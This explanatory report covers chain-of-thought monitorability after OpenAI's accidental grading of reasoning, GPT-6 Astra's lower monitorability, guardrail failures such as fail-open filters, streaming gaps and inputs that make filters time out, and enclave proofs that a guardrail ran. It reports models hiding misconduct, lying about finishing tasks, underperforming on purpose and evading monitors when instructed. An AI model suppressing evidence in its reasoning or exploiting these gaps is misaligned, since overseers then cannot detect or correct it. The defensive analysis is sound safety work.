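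Outsiders hadn't noticed either. Before the disclosure, Redwood Research had praised OpenAI in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* for apparently avoiding the mistake, and noted that its models seemed quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave. Anthropic had exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while OpenAI's affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

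OpenAI's analyses showed no clear loss of monitorability, though the company said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It shared a draft with Redwood Research, which published its own assessment in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The review mostly agrees with OpenAI and estimates that the analyses remove about 80% of the extra worry that the news would otherwise have caused about deploying these models.

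That reassurance comes mainly from two comparisons. OpenAI found that graders that saw the reasoning agreed with "blind" graders, which didn't, about as often as two blind graders with slightly different prompts agreed with each other. It also found that a standard monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on the score, but it did not rerun it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

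Redwood Research objects that both comparisons could miss a small but damaging effect. Two blind graders with different prompts might disagree 3% of the time, so the first comparison could not rule out a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning. In the review's hypothetical example, the model writes that it wants power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marks down only those attempts. The model learns to stop writing such things, but the monitorability score doesn't change because the rest of the reasoning stays the same.

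In that scenario the penalty applies to 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error. Redwood argues that OpenAI's training runs may be so large that even a tiny fraction of one exceeds the training in almost any published experiment on how quickly monitorability degrades. The corrected figure weakens this argument somewhat, but outsiders can't tell whether it holds because OpenAI treats the scale of its training as commercially sensitive.

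OpenAI's staff told Redwood they thought the scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. They edited the post to answer Redwood's most important questions. The post also describes experiments in which OpenAI graded reasoning on purpose. All but one of these had more affected samples than any released model had. The grading did not change the properties OpenAI looked at, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood accepts the result for those properties but thinks rare mentions of bad goals might respond to training at a different speed, and would like OpenAI to test those too.

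Redwood thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that the grading taught these models to suppress such evidence. Even if it did, Redwood expects the models' reasoning would still usually reveal an attempt to do damage. Suppression would therefore affect a run-time monitor less than it would affect researchers who read transcripts for early signs of misaligned goals. This holds only if the model needs to do some written planning to carry out the harmful act, which is less true of newer models.

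### Scoring what a monitor can infer

The "monitorability score" in this dispute comes from evaluations by Guan and colleagues. In each evaluation, the researchers establish a fact about the model's behaviour without reading its reasoning, then ask a monitor to infer that fact from what the model wrote or did.

An intervention evaluation changes something in the model's input and checks whether the monitor detects the effect of the change. For example, a model gets a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that a Stanford professor favours answer D. If the hint makes the model choose D more often, the monitor should find signs of the hint's influence in the reasoning. A process evaluation uses problems with only a few known routes to the right answer. For example, a physics question might require one of three results from relativity. When the model answers correctly, the monitor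 should be able to find one of those routes in the reasoning. An outcome-property evaluation uses results that reveal the model's behaviour by themselves. If a coding task is impossible and the tests pass anyway, the model must have tampered with something, and the monitor should detect the tampering.

For an outcome-property evaluation, the score is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of harmless cases that it clears. Suppose a model cheats in 40 of 200 runs. The monitor flags 34 of those 40 (0.85) and clears 152 of the other 160 (0.95), so it scores 0.85 × 0.95, or about 0.81. Tossing a coin would score 0.25, and flagging everything would score 0.

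The g-mean² score doesn't depend on how often the model misbehaves, so it can be used to compare models. If a better-behaved model cheated in 40 of 2,000 runs, a monitor with the same error rates would raise 34 correct flags and 98 false ones. The reasoning would be just as informative as before and the g-mean² would still be 0.81, but the proportion of flags that were correct would drop from 81% to 26%.

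Intervention evaluations need an adjustment because some models would have chosen D without the hint. If a model picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it, the hint must account for at least (0.85 − 0.25) ÷ 0.85, or 71%, of the D answers in the hinted runs. Guan and colleagues divide the monitor's flag rate on those answers by this minimum and cap the result at 1. A monitor that flags 60% of them gets 0.60 ÷ 0.71, or 0.85. They multiply this by √(true negative rate with the hint × true negative rate without it), so that a monitor can't score well by clearing only the runs without a hint.

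The adjustment is lenient. If the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, the hint actually accounts for 94% of the D answers. A monitor that flags 71% of the D answers receives the maximum sensitivity score even though it misses a quarter of the influenced answers. Process evaluations are even more lenient because the TNR is set to 1, as there is no sound way to define a negative case.

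Guan and colleagues tested how much the reasoning contributes by giving a monitor built on GPT-5 Thinking either the reasoning alone, the actions and final answers alone, or everything from the same runs. The monitor did much better with the reasoning alone than with the actions and answers alone, and generally best with everything. Its performance without the reasoning was quite low in these tests, which indicates how much protection would remain if the reasoning became worthless. Longer reasoning also made models easier to monitor.

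The results were worse when tools failed and a model falsely claimed to have finished a task. Its reasoning sometimes contained no sign of the lie, probably because such a simple lie needs no planning.

Guan and colleagues also tested whether their evaluations could detect damage. They trained one model to make its reasoning generally uninformative, and the overall score fell sharply. They trained another to avoid three topics, including reward hacking, and the score fell slightly in only one of 13 evaluations. They suspect that those topics came up too rarely in training for the pressure to have much effect. The second result matters more for the accidental grading because a steady average, though good evidence against broad damage, is weak evidence against damage limited to a few topics.

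The score can also fall when nothing is wrong. In one training run, monitorability seemed to decline on a test of deliberate underperformance because the model had mostly stopped underperforming on purpose, and the monitor was failing to find a motive behind unintentional mistakes. Guan and colleagues fixed this in April 2026 by using some of the samples to decide whether an effect was real and the rest to calculate the score. They now leave out an intervention result when fewer than 10% of the problems show a positive effect, and other results when there are fewer than three positive cases. A model that rarely misbehaves will therefore have some scores missing, and a developer shouldn't fill them in with the previous model's scores.

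### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In December, Guan and colleagues found no material loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning in the two large training runs they examined. In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' limited control over their own reasoning as reassuring for safety. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that chain-of-thought monitorability was substantially lower than in earlier models.

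Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most reasoning lengths, both when the monitor saw only the chain of thought and when it saw everything, as OpenAI's production monitor does. Astra scored higher when the monitor saw only actions. Part of that gain was real, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them, but in one test Astra scored better only because it hid its misconduct less skilfully.

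Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning. Astra more often wrote almost nothing or nothing, and the gap mostly closed when it wrote more. At the same medium effort setting, it wrote substantially less than Sol and scored lower in almost every test. A company that switched from Sol to Astra without changing the setting would give its monitor less to read. In two tests, one on destructive actions and one on whether a patient's own opinion swayed a diagnosis, Astra stayed harder to monitor even when it wrote more. It gave a plausible independent rationale for an answer that the intervention had influenced.

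OpenAI included results from evaluations run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI gave models competition maths problems and did not let them write out any reasoning. Astra solved half of the problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol solved half of those that take 3.6 minutes, although AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. A model that can do more without writing leaves less evidence for monitors that read its reasoning. Astra also followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning in 93% of samples, up from 48%, and its writing was more compressed, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear.

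AISI also found that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. Outside users see these summaries instead of the reasoning itself, so a monitor that relied on them would have received mostly blanks. A simple count of missing summaries would reveal this fault, but not the other changes.

Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to, but monitors that also saw its actions were usually much harder to evade. AISI did not test evasion and made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability. OpenAI justified releasing Astra by arguing that it was better aligned than Sol. Some of the evidence for this comes from monitors that read Astra's reasoning, so the loss of monitorability weakens that evidence a little.

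OpenAI is fairly confident that nobody had directly graded Astra's reasoning to any significant extent. If so, the detector built after the earlier mistake could work perfectly and still give no warning of this decline. Pachocki offers other explanations for the decline: agents now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pretraining lets them do more without writing anything.

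An OpenAI study of 10 November 2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, supports parts of this account. Wang, Low and colleagues found that better text prediction in the base model and some architecture changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' output can increase its control over what it writes. They expect chain-of-thought monitoring to get harder as models grow more capable, but call both abilities imperfect proxies. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, in some of the tests models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors.

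### What can change between releases

A developer can check for accidental grading continuously, because the check needs only the text that each grader receives. The developer could place a harmless marker in the reasoning of a few training attempts and raise an alarm if it turns up in a grader's input. The developer should also occasionally expose some reasoning to a grader on purpose, to confirm that the alarm works. This check would have caught OpenAI's mistake before the models were released, but it doesn't detect indirect pressure. Redwood Research notes that grading a model's final answers can also change its reasoning, and that a model trained on an older model's output may inherit its habits. Redwood suspects that either could matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

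Monitorability evaluations take many runs on specially built tasks, so developers mostly report them once per model. OpenAI has promised to include them in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models as long as chain-of-thought monitoring remains important to its safety strategy.

Several things can change before the next card, and none of them would produce an error message. OpenAI notes that the scores it lists for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, so a model can change while keeping its name. A company may lower the reasoning effort to save money, or replace the model behind the monitor. Its agents may also move on to longer tasks, and AISI has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning becomes less legible in later turns.

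As an inexpensive check, the company running the coding agent could record the length of the reasoning before each action and the share of actions with no reasoning. If that share rose from 3% to 12% on the day somebody changed a setting, an alert could go out within hours. These counts would miss reasoning that is fluent but misleading, so the company also needs a standing set of test tasks with known answers. Such a set can detect only large changes in the monitor's catch rate. With 50 runs in which the agent cheats, a monitor whose true catch rate is 85% will typically score between 75% and 95% by chance.

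The company also has to decide in advance what result is bad enough to act on. OpenAI says it will not accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment generalises, but it gives no number for that limit. If the score falls too far, the company could give more weight to activation probes, which don't depend on the written text, or require a person to approve risky actions. It could also switch to a smaller model that reasons at greater length. Guan and colleagues found that this can match the larger model's performance and make the agent easier to monitor, but it uses more computing, which they call a "monitorability tax".

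## Content filters on AI services when the filter fails

A company that builds a product on somebody else's model can put content filters on the text that goes into the model and the text that comes out, but it usually can't read the model's full chain of thought. A content filter is a guardrail that classifies text, for example as hateful, violent or an attempt to trick the model, and then passes, changes or blocks it. Some cloud providers build filters into the service that supplies the model. A company can also run its own filters, either in a software library inside its application or in a gateway, a separate server through which the application sends its requests to models.

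### One request through two filters

Suppose a customer types a question into a bank's chat assistant. An input filter checks the question, the model writes an answer, and an output filter checks the answer before the customer sees it. Each filter is often a separate model on another server. A call to that server may return an error, for example because a password has expired, or take longer than the application will wait (a timeout). An overloaded filter rejects requests or responds slowly, so an overload appears to the application as a burst of errors and timeouts.

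When the input filter fails to return a verdict, the software must either send the question to the model unscreened or refuse it. If it sends the question, the output filter may still catch a harmful answer. But if the assistant can use tools, a malicious instruction might make it transfer money without writing anything the output filter would block.

If the model itself fails, there is no answer to filter. Many applications then try a backup model, which is safe only if the same filters cover the backup.

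When the output filter fails, the model has already finished its answer and there is no later check. The bank has already paid for the answer, so releasing it is somewhat tempting. If the application streams its answers, sending each piece as the model writes it, the customer may already have read half of the answer.

Some products overlap these steps to save time. In TrueFoundry's gateway, guardrails that rewrite the question, such as one that removes card numbers, finish before the model starts. Guardrails that only accept or reject the question run alongside the model, and the gateway cancels the model's work if one rejects it. Starting the model early is harmless if the gateway can discard the answer. A tool call can have irreversible effects, so the gateway checks its arguments before the tool runs.

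### Azure OpenAI

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service runs the prompt and the answer through classifiers that grade hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at four levels of severity. A block is easy to see because the service rejects a harmful prompt with an HTTP 400 error and sets a blocked answer's `finish_reason` field to "content_filter".

A failure of the filter is much harder to see, because the service fails open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request still completes without filtering if the filter is down or can't finish in time. The response has the status code 200, like any successful one, and an ordinary `finish_reason`. The failure appears as an error object in `content_filter_results`, with the code `content_filter_error` and the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises customers to check for this object. The overview doesn't describe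 overload separately, but a filter that answers too late because it is overloaded would fall under the same rule.

The customer's own code has to detect a filter failure, and the field that reports it is easily lost. In Microsoft's examples, a response that passed the filters contains no moderation details, so if a library between Azure and the application drops fields it doesn't recognise, an unfiltered response looks the same as one that passed. An explicit "passed" result would be safer, because the application could then treat its absence as a fault.

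The error may also appear in the wrong field. In *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a customer quoted a response from January 2024 that had the error in `content_filter_result` (singular), while `content_filter_results` was empty. Code that followed Microsoft's advice exactly would have missed the error. This is a single old case, and the answer was empty, so no harmful content was returned. Searching the whole response for the error code would still be prudent.

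### Settings in gateways and libraries

Other products let the customer choose what happens when the filter fails. TrueFoundry has three settings. "Enforce" blocks a request if it breaks a rule or if the guardrail fails. "Enforce But Ignore On Error" blocks requests that break a rule but lets requests through if the guardrail fails. "Audit" lets every request through and only records what the guardrail found. TrueFoundry recommends starting with "Audit", moving to "Enforce But Ignore On Error", and using "Enforce" where the customer needs strict compliance.

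Mend's *Error handling* describes a guardrail library that fails open by default. When a guardrail crashes, the request can continue, and the result has `execution_failed` set to true and `enforcement_triggered` set to false. A strict setting passes the error to the application, which can then refuse the request. Mend calls the default "fail-safe", a term many engineers use for a system that stops when it breaks, so a customer who chose settings by their names could easily pick the wrong one.

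API7's *Guardrail Policy Behavior* covers a gateway called AISIX, where the operator decides whether an unavailable check stops traffic or lets it pass.

| Product and setting | What happens when the check fails | Where the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI | Request completes unfiltered | Error object in the response |
| TrueFoundry, Enforce | Gateway blocks the request | Request trace |
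| TrueFoundry, Enforce But Ignore On Error | Request goes through | Request trace |
| Mend, default | Request can continue | `execution_failed` in the result |
| Mend, strict | Application receives an error and can refuse | The error itself |
| API7, fail-open | Request goes through | Bypass reason in the usage record |
| API7, fail-closed | Gateway blocks the request | `error_type` in the latency data |

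Two of these signals could mislead an operator who watches only the number of blocks. With Mend's default, a crashed guardrail triggers no enforcement, so a day of crashes looks like a day with unusually few violations. When AISIX fails closed, it records the result as "blocked", so an outage looks like a surge in attacks unless the operator also reads `error_type`.

### Whether to let requests through

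A filter that fails on 0.1% of 10 million daily requests returns no verdict on 10,000 requests a day. A fail-open service lets them through unscreened, and a fail-closed service refuses them.

Defenders of failing open can point out that nearly all of those requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and a working filter catches 95% of those. The filter then misses about 500 of the day's 10,000 harmful requests even if it never fails. Random failures would raise that to about 510, so failing closed would refuse 9,990 harmless requests to stop about ten more harmful ones. Refusals disrupt agents more than people because agents make many calls. An agent that needs 200 model calls to finish a task has an 18% chance of meeting at least one refusal (1 − 0.999^200). Failing closed also lets anyone who can overload the filter take down the whole service. TrueFoundry similarly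 calls ignoring errors "the safest default", where "safest" mostly refers to availability, because an outage at a guardrail provider then won't break the customer's application.

The calculation assumes that failures are random, but attackers have a strong incentive to cause them deliberately. Even if failures are random, someone who sends the same harmful request 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting it past the filter unscreened at least once. An attacker may also find an input that makes the filter fail, such as a very long text that takes too long to scan. Nearly all of that attacker's requests would then get through, while the overall failure rate would barely change.

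Failing open also weakens what anyone can claim about a guardrail. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) proves that a guardrail prevents every unsafe action by an agent if four conditions hold: every action passes through the guardrail, the guardrail judges each action against an accurate record of what has already happened, a mandatory check rejects every unsafe action before the system releases it, and a rejection or failure stops the action. A fail-open guardrail violates the last condition by design. Failing open also hides the guardrail's faults, as it did in Wu's assistant.

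Failing open seems reasonable for a chat assistant whose worst likely output is an offensive sentence. It seems hard to defend for an agent that can move money or delete files, because one unscreened action can do more harm than 10,000 refusals. A company can also set the rule separately for each guardrail, for example by having checks on tool calls fail closed and checks for rude language fail open.

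The company can make the choice less painful. If failures are independent, retrying each failed check once reduces 10,000 failures a day to about ten. But the same 0.1% failure rate could come from a single 86-second outage, when retries would fail too and add to the load. For outages, the company could keep a simpler second filter from a different provider, or let the assistant answer questions but not use tools. It could also let through a limited number of unscreened requests, say 500 an hour, and refuse the rest. The refusals would also make the outage visible, because customers would complain.

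### Routes that no filter screens

Some requests never reach a filter. Unlike a failed check, this produces no error, so it doesn't show up in the error count.

Streaming is a common reason that output filters don't run. TrueFoundry skips output guardrails on streamed answers because the guardrails need the complete text. NeuralTrust, another gateway vendor, warns that some of its guardrail policies can't inspect or block streamed answers in real time. A developer who turns on streaming to make the assistant feel faster may therefore disable output filtering without changing any safety setting.

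A service can avoid showing customers unfiltered text by holding it back until the filter has scanned it. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Amazon's Bedrock service does this by default with each piece of an answer, which adds some delay. Some guardrails in API7's gateway also hold text back until it passes the filter. Azure OpenAI sends segments as the model completes them and stops when it detects something it should filter, so the customer may already have read the beginning of the answer.

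Microsoft does not apply its filter to audio models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech, or to certain models that customers deploy through what it calls serverless APIs. Microsoft built and tested the Azure classifiers for the four main categories for eight languages, and warns that quality may vary in others. The filter still runs on a prompt in Polish or Hindi, but the customer has less reason to trust the result.

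By default, TrueFoundry removes the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, before it sends a conversation to a guardrail. The only exception is the guardrail from the security company CrowdStrike, which reads the system prompt but never changes it. Removing the prompt is sensible when it contains only the developer's own words, but if an application pastes a customer's document into it, none of the other guardrails checks the document. AISIX, API7's gateway, has an option to check only the latest turn of a conversation, which saves repeated work but also leaves out system messages. Its guardrails that mask sensitive text can't change the signed reasoning blocks of Anthropic's models, so AISIX forwards those blocks unchanged.

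Attachment can fail here, as it did for OpenAI's agents. In AISIX, a guardrail inspects nothing until the operator attaches it to some traffic, and creating one through the programming interface doesn't attach it. The dashboard labels such a guardrail "Not attached" and the gateway logs one warning. Two other rules in API7's documentation are easier to overlook. A guardrail attached to one model does not run on requests that reach the model through a group that shares traffic among several models. And a guardrail attached to every model whose name begins with "openai/" stops covering "openai/gpt-4o" once somebody creates a separate entry with that exact name. Only guardrails attached to the new entry then apply, so an engineer tidying up a list of names could accidentally remove a filter.

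### What to record for every request

To find failures and gaps, the company needs a record from each filter for each request. The record should distinguish at least "safe", "blocked", "changed" and "not run", and include the reason if the filter did not run.

The software should also write "not run" in the record before the check starts and replace it when a verdict arrives, so that the record is still correct if the check crashes. Microsoft has published code for recording guardrail decisions, but its usage example opens the record with the decision "allow", runs the check, then changes the decision to "deny". If the check crashed before that change and nothing else marked the error, the record would still read "allow".

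Next, the company should compare the number of verdicts with a count of requests that doesn't come from the filter, such as the model provider's bill. Suppose the bill lists 10 million answers for one day, while the output filter's records show 9,940,000 marked safe, 20,000 blocked and 10,000 not run, for a total of 9,970,000. The other 30,000 answers, three times the number of known failures, have no record. Breaking the counts down by application might show that all 30,000 came from a team that had just switched on streaming.

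Error counts and response times give earlier warning. If the application waits at most 500 milliseconds for a verdict, and the slowest 1% of checks have gone from 200 to 450 milliseconds since Monday, timeouts are probably coming. A filter that suddenly gets much faster may be returning verdicts without examining the text. API7's gateway measures response times by guardrail and result, but it doesn't time every kind of masking.

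Each record should also name the version of the filter and of its rules, so that an engineer who sees the number of blocks halve can check whether either one changed. Microsoft's record has fields for both versions and for a hash of the input, which is a short code computed from the text. Comparing that hash with a hash of the text the model received would show whether the filter and the model received the same text, as long as no guardrail was supposed to rewrite it in between.

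Keeping such records takes little computing time. Ferrando measured 76 to 86 microseconds to write an audit record on a laptop. At the upper figure, writing 10 million records a day would take about 14 minutes of processing. Storage and privacy are likely to be bigger concerns, but a verdict record doesn't have to contain the customer's text. The record is useful mainly to the company, because some laws require logs and an outsider may want stronger proof that the filter ran.

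There seems to be no common format for these records yet. OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets shared names for telemetry, has conventions for generative AI that cover model calls, tool calls, agents and token counts, but the list in its *Gen AI* has no entry for a guardrail. The closest fields are for an evaluation's name, score, label and explanation. These could hold a verdict of "safe" but have no defined way to show that a check didn't run. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Wang's overview of the new repository doesn't mention a guardrail record either, though the conventions are still in development and one could be added.

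Vendors have meanwhile created their own formats for guardrail records. Microsoft's code attaches a guardrail record to the model or tool call it protects. NVIDIA uses its own event names in NeMo Guardrails and labels them as outside the OpenTelemetry conventions. Mend marks a record as an error only if the guardrail itself failed, and treats a block as a successful check. This is a good rule because the error count then equals the number of checks that didn't run. But a company with two of these products has to translate one format into the other before adding up the totals. It may also have to turn the records on, since guardrail configurations on NVIDIA's platform produce none by default, according to NVIDIA's *Observability for NeMo Guardrails*.

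### Probing a live filter

A complete set of records shows that the filter ran, but not that it still recognises harm. To test that, the company can send synthetic probes (in this case, prompts the filter should block) along the same route as customers' requests.

Suppose the filter normally catches 95% of such probes. A single miss is then weak evidence of a fault, but the chance that the filter misses two particular probes in a row is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, so the company might set an alarm to go off after two consecutive misses. If it sends a probe every five minutes, the alarm would detect a filter that has stopped working within ten minutes. But at 288 probes a day, even a filter working normally would set off about five alarms a week. If the catch rate fell to 80%, an alarm would come after 30 probes on average, or two and a half hours, but an engineer used to five false alarms a week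 would have little reason to believe it.

A larger batch separates the two cases better. With 100 independent probes, a healthy filter misses five on average, and one that has fallen to 80% misses 20. The company could raise an alarm at 11 or more misses. If *m* is the chance of missing any one probe, the chance of an alarm is

P(alarm) = 1 − Σ C(100, *k*) *m*^*k* (1 − *m*)^(100 − *k*), summed over *k* from 0 to 10

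where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* probes out of 100.

| True catch rate | Chance of an alarm from one batch |
|---|---|
| 95% | about 1% |
| 90% | 42% |
| 85% | 90% |
| 80% | 99% |

With one batch a day, the company would get a false alarm about every three months. It would probably overlook a fall to 90% on any one day, even though the filter's misses had doubled. Over a week of daily batches, however, the chance of at least one alarm is about 98%. It makes sense to use both methods, with a single probe every few minutes to find a filter that has stopped working and a daily batch to find one that has weakened. The company could cut false alarms from the single probes to about one a month by waiting for three misses in a row, which delays the alarm by only five minutes.

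These figures hold only if the probes are independent. Sending one prompt 100 times is closer to a single test, because many classifiers give the same text the same score every time. If the company sends such a classifier the same set of 100 prompts every day, it should see the same five misses each time. A sixth miss would show, without a statistical test, that something had changed.

A fixed set of probes becomes outdated, though. Attackers invent new tricks, and a vendor may tune its filter on examples much like the probes, so the filter can keep catching 95% of the set while missing more and more real attacks. The catch rate on probes helps show whether the filter has changed, but it is a poor measure of how well the filter would handle a new attack. The company could replace 20 of the 100 prompts each month with recent attacks and keep the other 80 for comparison. If its customers write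 in Polish, some of the probes should be in Polish.

The batch also needs harmless prompts, because a filter that blocked everything would catch every harmful probe. Probes are a poor way to find occasional failures. If the filter fails to run on 0.1% of requests, a batch of 100 has a 90% chance of containing no such failure, so the company also needs the verdict records. A daily batch of harmful prompts sent to test Azure's filter might look like abuse to Microsoft, which separately monitors how customers use the service.

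### A working guardrail that sees too little

A guardrail can also run without errors on every request and still give wrong verdicts because what it can observe of the activity has changed. Ferrando deliberately produced this failure in a small experiment with scripted requests. An agent handling computer incidents needed approval for each incident before sending outsiders a report about it. One monitor tracked approvals and checked that the right one had come before each report. Another read each report's destination and text. Both were active throughout, and either could block a report.

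The agent made eight requests to send a report, six of them unsafe. When the first monitor received every event with its incident label, the two monitors blocked all six unsafe requests and allowed the two safe ones. Ferrando then removed the labels, and one unsafe report went out. The agent had obtained approval for incident A but sent a report about incident B. Without labels, this looked the same as an approval and a report for incident A.

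In a third version, the first monitor received only events from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard the agent used to call its reporting tool. The approvals took place outside MCP, so the monitor received no record of them and blocked both safe reports. No unsafe report got through, but an operator who saw legitimate work fail might well have switched the monitor off.

No monitor crashed and no event went missing in any of the three versions, so a heartbeat or an error count would have looked normal. With only eight requests, the experiment gives no idea how often this happens in practice. It does show how it happens, and Ferrando states the general condition. Let obs(*τ*) be what a monitor sees of a history of events *τ*, and b(*τ*) the correct verdict on that history. The monitor can always be right only if, for any two possible histories *τ* and *τ′*,

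obs(*τ*) = obs(*τ′*) implies b(*τ*) = b(*τ′*)

A monitor can judge every history correctly only if histories that give it the same input require the same verdict. If they don't, a better model in the monitor won't help, because the input lacks the information needed to tell them apart.

A change that seems harmless can break this condition. In another of Ferrando's experiments, an approval expired after six steps, and the monitor counted only the steps that reached it. If an engineer reduced the logging so that four of the nine steps since an approval no longer reached the monitor, it would count five steps and accept the expired approval.

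Ferrando's software marks a monitor as out of step when it detects a gap in the delivery of events. This would not have caught the missing labels, because every event still arrived. The company could count events without a label, as the coding agent's owners would count records with an empty command field. It could also send two probes after every change to the logging. One would be a report on incident B with approval only for A, which the monitor should block. This probe would have exposed the missing labels. The other would be a report on A with approval for A, which the monitor should allow. This would have exposed the missing approvals.

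## Cryptographic proof that a guardrail ran

Only somebody with access to the company's systems can search its verdict records or compare them with a bill. The bank's customers don't have that access, and an auditor has it only if the bank grants it, as OpenAI did for METR and Redwood Research. An outsider sees only the assistant's answer, which looks the same whether or not a guardrail checked it.

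Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that lets a developer prove to a user that a response went through a named guardrail. They assume the developer may be careless or dishonest. The guardrail's code must be public, but the developer's agent, including its system prompt, can stay secret.

### Measuring code in an enclave

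The system runs in a trusted execution environment (often called an enclave), an isolated area that the computer's hardware protects from the rest of the machine. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, this protection holds even if someone has compromised the operating system.

When a program starts in an enclave, the platform computes a hash of its code, called a measurement. Changing one line of the program changes the measurement. In attestation, the platform signs a statement of the measurement with a key the program's owner doesn't have. Jin and colleagues used AWS's Nitro Enclaves. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* explains that the signed attestation documents come from the Nitro Hypervisor, the AWS software that manages the enclaves.

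The proof takes five steps:

1. The developer loads a public "wrapper" program, which contains the guardrail and its settings, into the enclave. The platform records the measurement, *m*.
2. The developer gives the wrapper the private agent. Because this happens after the measurement, *m* reveals nothing about the agent.
3. A user sends an input, *x*. The wrapper runs the agent and applies the guardrail to its inputs, tool calls and outputs, which produces a response, *r*.
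4. The wrapper computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*) and asks the platform for an attestation document.
5. The platform signs a document containing *m* and *d*, and the user receives it with the response.

The user then makes three checks. The signature must trace back to AWS's published root certificate, or the document is a forgery. The measurement *m* must match that of the published wrapper, which the user can build from source and measure independently, or the developer has changed the guardrail. Finally, *d* must match the hash of the question sent and the answer received, or someone has altered the text. The user can trust *d* because the code that computes it is public and *m* shows that this code ran.

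The signed document doesn't record the guardrail's verdict. If the public code releases only responses that pass, the user can infer that this one passed, but only by reading the code, including how it handles a guardrail crash. A wrapper that fails open would produce a valid document for an unchecked response. Also including the verdict, or "not run", in the hash would be safer.

The user also needs the right measurement to compare with. The project page, Sahara AI's *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tells users to check the hash of the application code. The attestation document also contains a hash of the whole enclave image, including its operating system, and a stricter user would check both. The expected value on the page differs from the one in the paper's example, presumably because the code had changed. A user with an old value would reject a genuine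 document, so the developer has to publish a new value with every release.

### Old documents and the missing nonce

A dishonest developer could carry out a replay attack by saving a response and its document, switching the enclave off, and sending both again later. Including *x* in the hash limits the attack to users who ask the same question in the same words.

The usual defence is a nonce, a random number that the user chooses for one request and that must appear in the signed document. A document signed before the request can't contain that number. *Freshness for Evidence in CSRs* (Tschofenig, 2026), a draft internet standard, requires the nonce to come from the party checking or relying on the evidence. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* describes synchronised clocks as an alternative. AWS's document format has an optional nonce field. AWS's *Get the NitroTPM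 Attestation Document* (2025), which covers a related product, says that a nonce lets an outside service tell a live machine from an impersonator reusing an old document.

Jin and colleagues generate a new document for every input but describe no nonce, and the sample document on the project page has only a timestamp, which helps if the user checks it. Checking certificate dates gives some further protection, because the signing certificate expires three hours after AWS issues it, according to AWS News' *Validating attestation documents produced by AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2023). A document from several days ago would fail that check, but one from an hour ago might pass.

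The public demonstration, a Telegram bot, is easier to exploit because it hashes the response without the question. A developer could present one cautious answer, such as "No, that is too risky", and its document as the reply to a different question. A user who didn't check the timestamp would find nothing wrong. Hashing the question and adding a nonce would fix this, and neither looks difficult.

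In the paper's example conversation, the bot also writes "tee_verified: true" in the chat. A bot with no enclave could write the same words, so the user has to request the full document and check it with separate software.

### Tests, delay and cost

Jin and colleagues simulated three attacks by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the document in 100, and the response in another 100. The three checks caught every change. They target these attacks, so the result shows that the implementation works as designed. The simulations did not include replay attacks or an agent that attacks the wrapper from inside.

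The timing tests used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as its model. One guardrail was Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter classifier for unsafe text. The other was Loki, which extracts claims from a response and checks them by searching the web.

| Step | Without enclave | With enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Response in the Llama Guard test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
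| Loki fact check | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Response in the Loki test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Creating the document took another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. Jin and colleagues attribute the slowdown to encryption and the network proxies that connect the enclave to the outside. The percentages are rough because response times varied widely between runs. A chat user would probably tolerate an extra second, but an agent making 200 model calls in a row would take two or three minutes longer.

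The enclave needed a larger machine because it keeps its whole operating system and software in memory. That machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the $0.0104 machine that could run the agent alone. The difference is about $130 a month, though it would be smaller for a developer who already rents a large machine.

In the test, the guardrail's classifier ran outside the enclave. The wrapper sent text to Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, an outside service, so *m* covered the code that called the classifier but not the classifier itself. If OpenRouter had substituted a weaker model, every check would still have passed. Jin and colleagues say that the wrapper can confirm it is connected to the real service, but that users must decide whether to trust that service.

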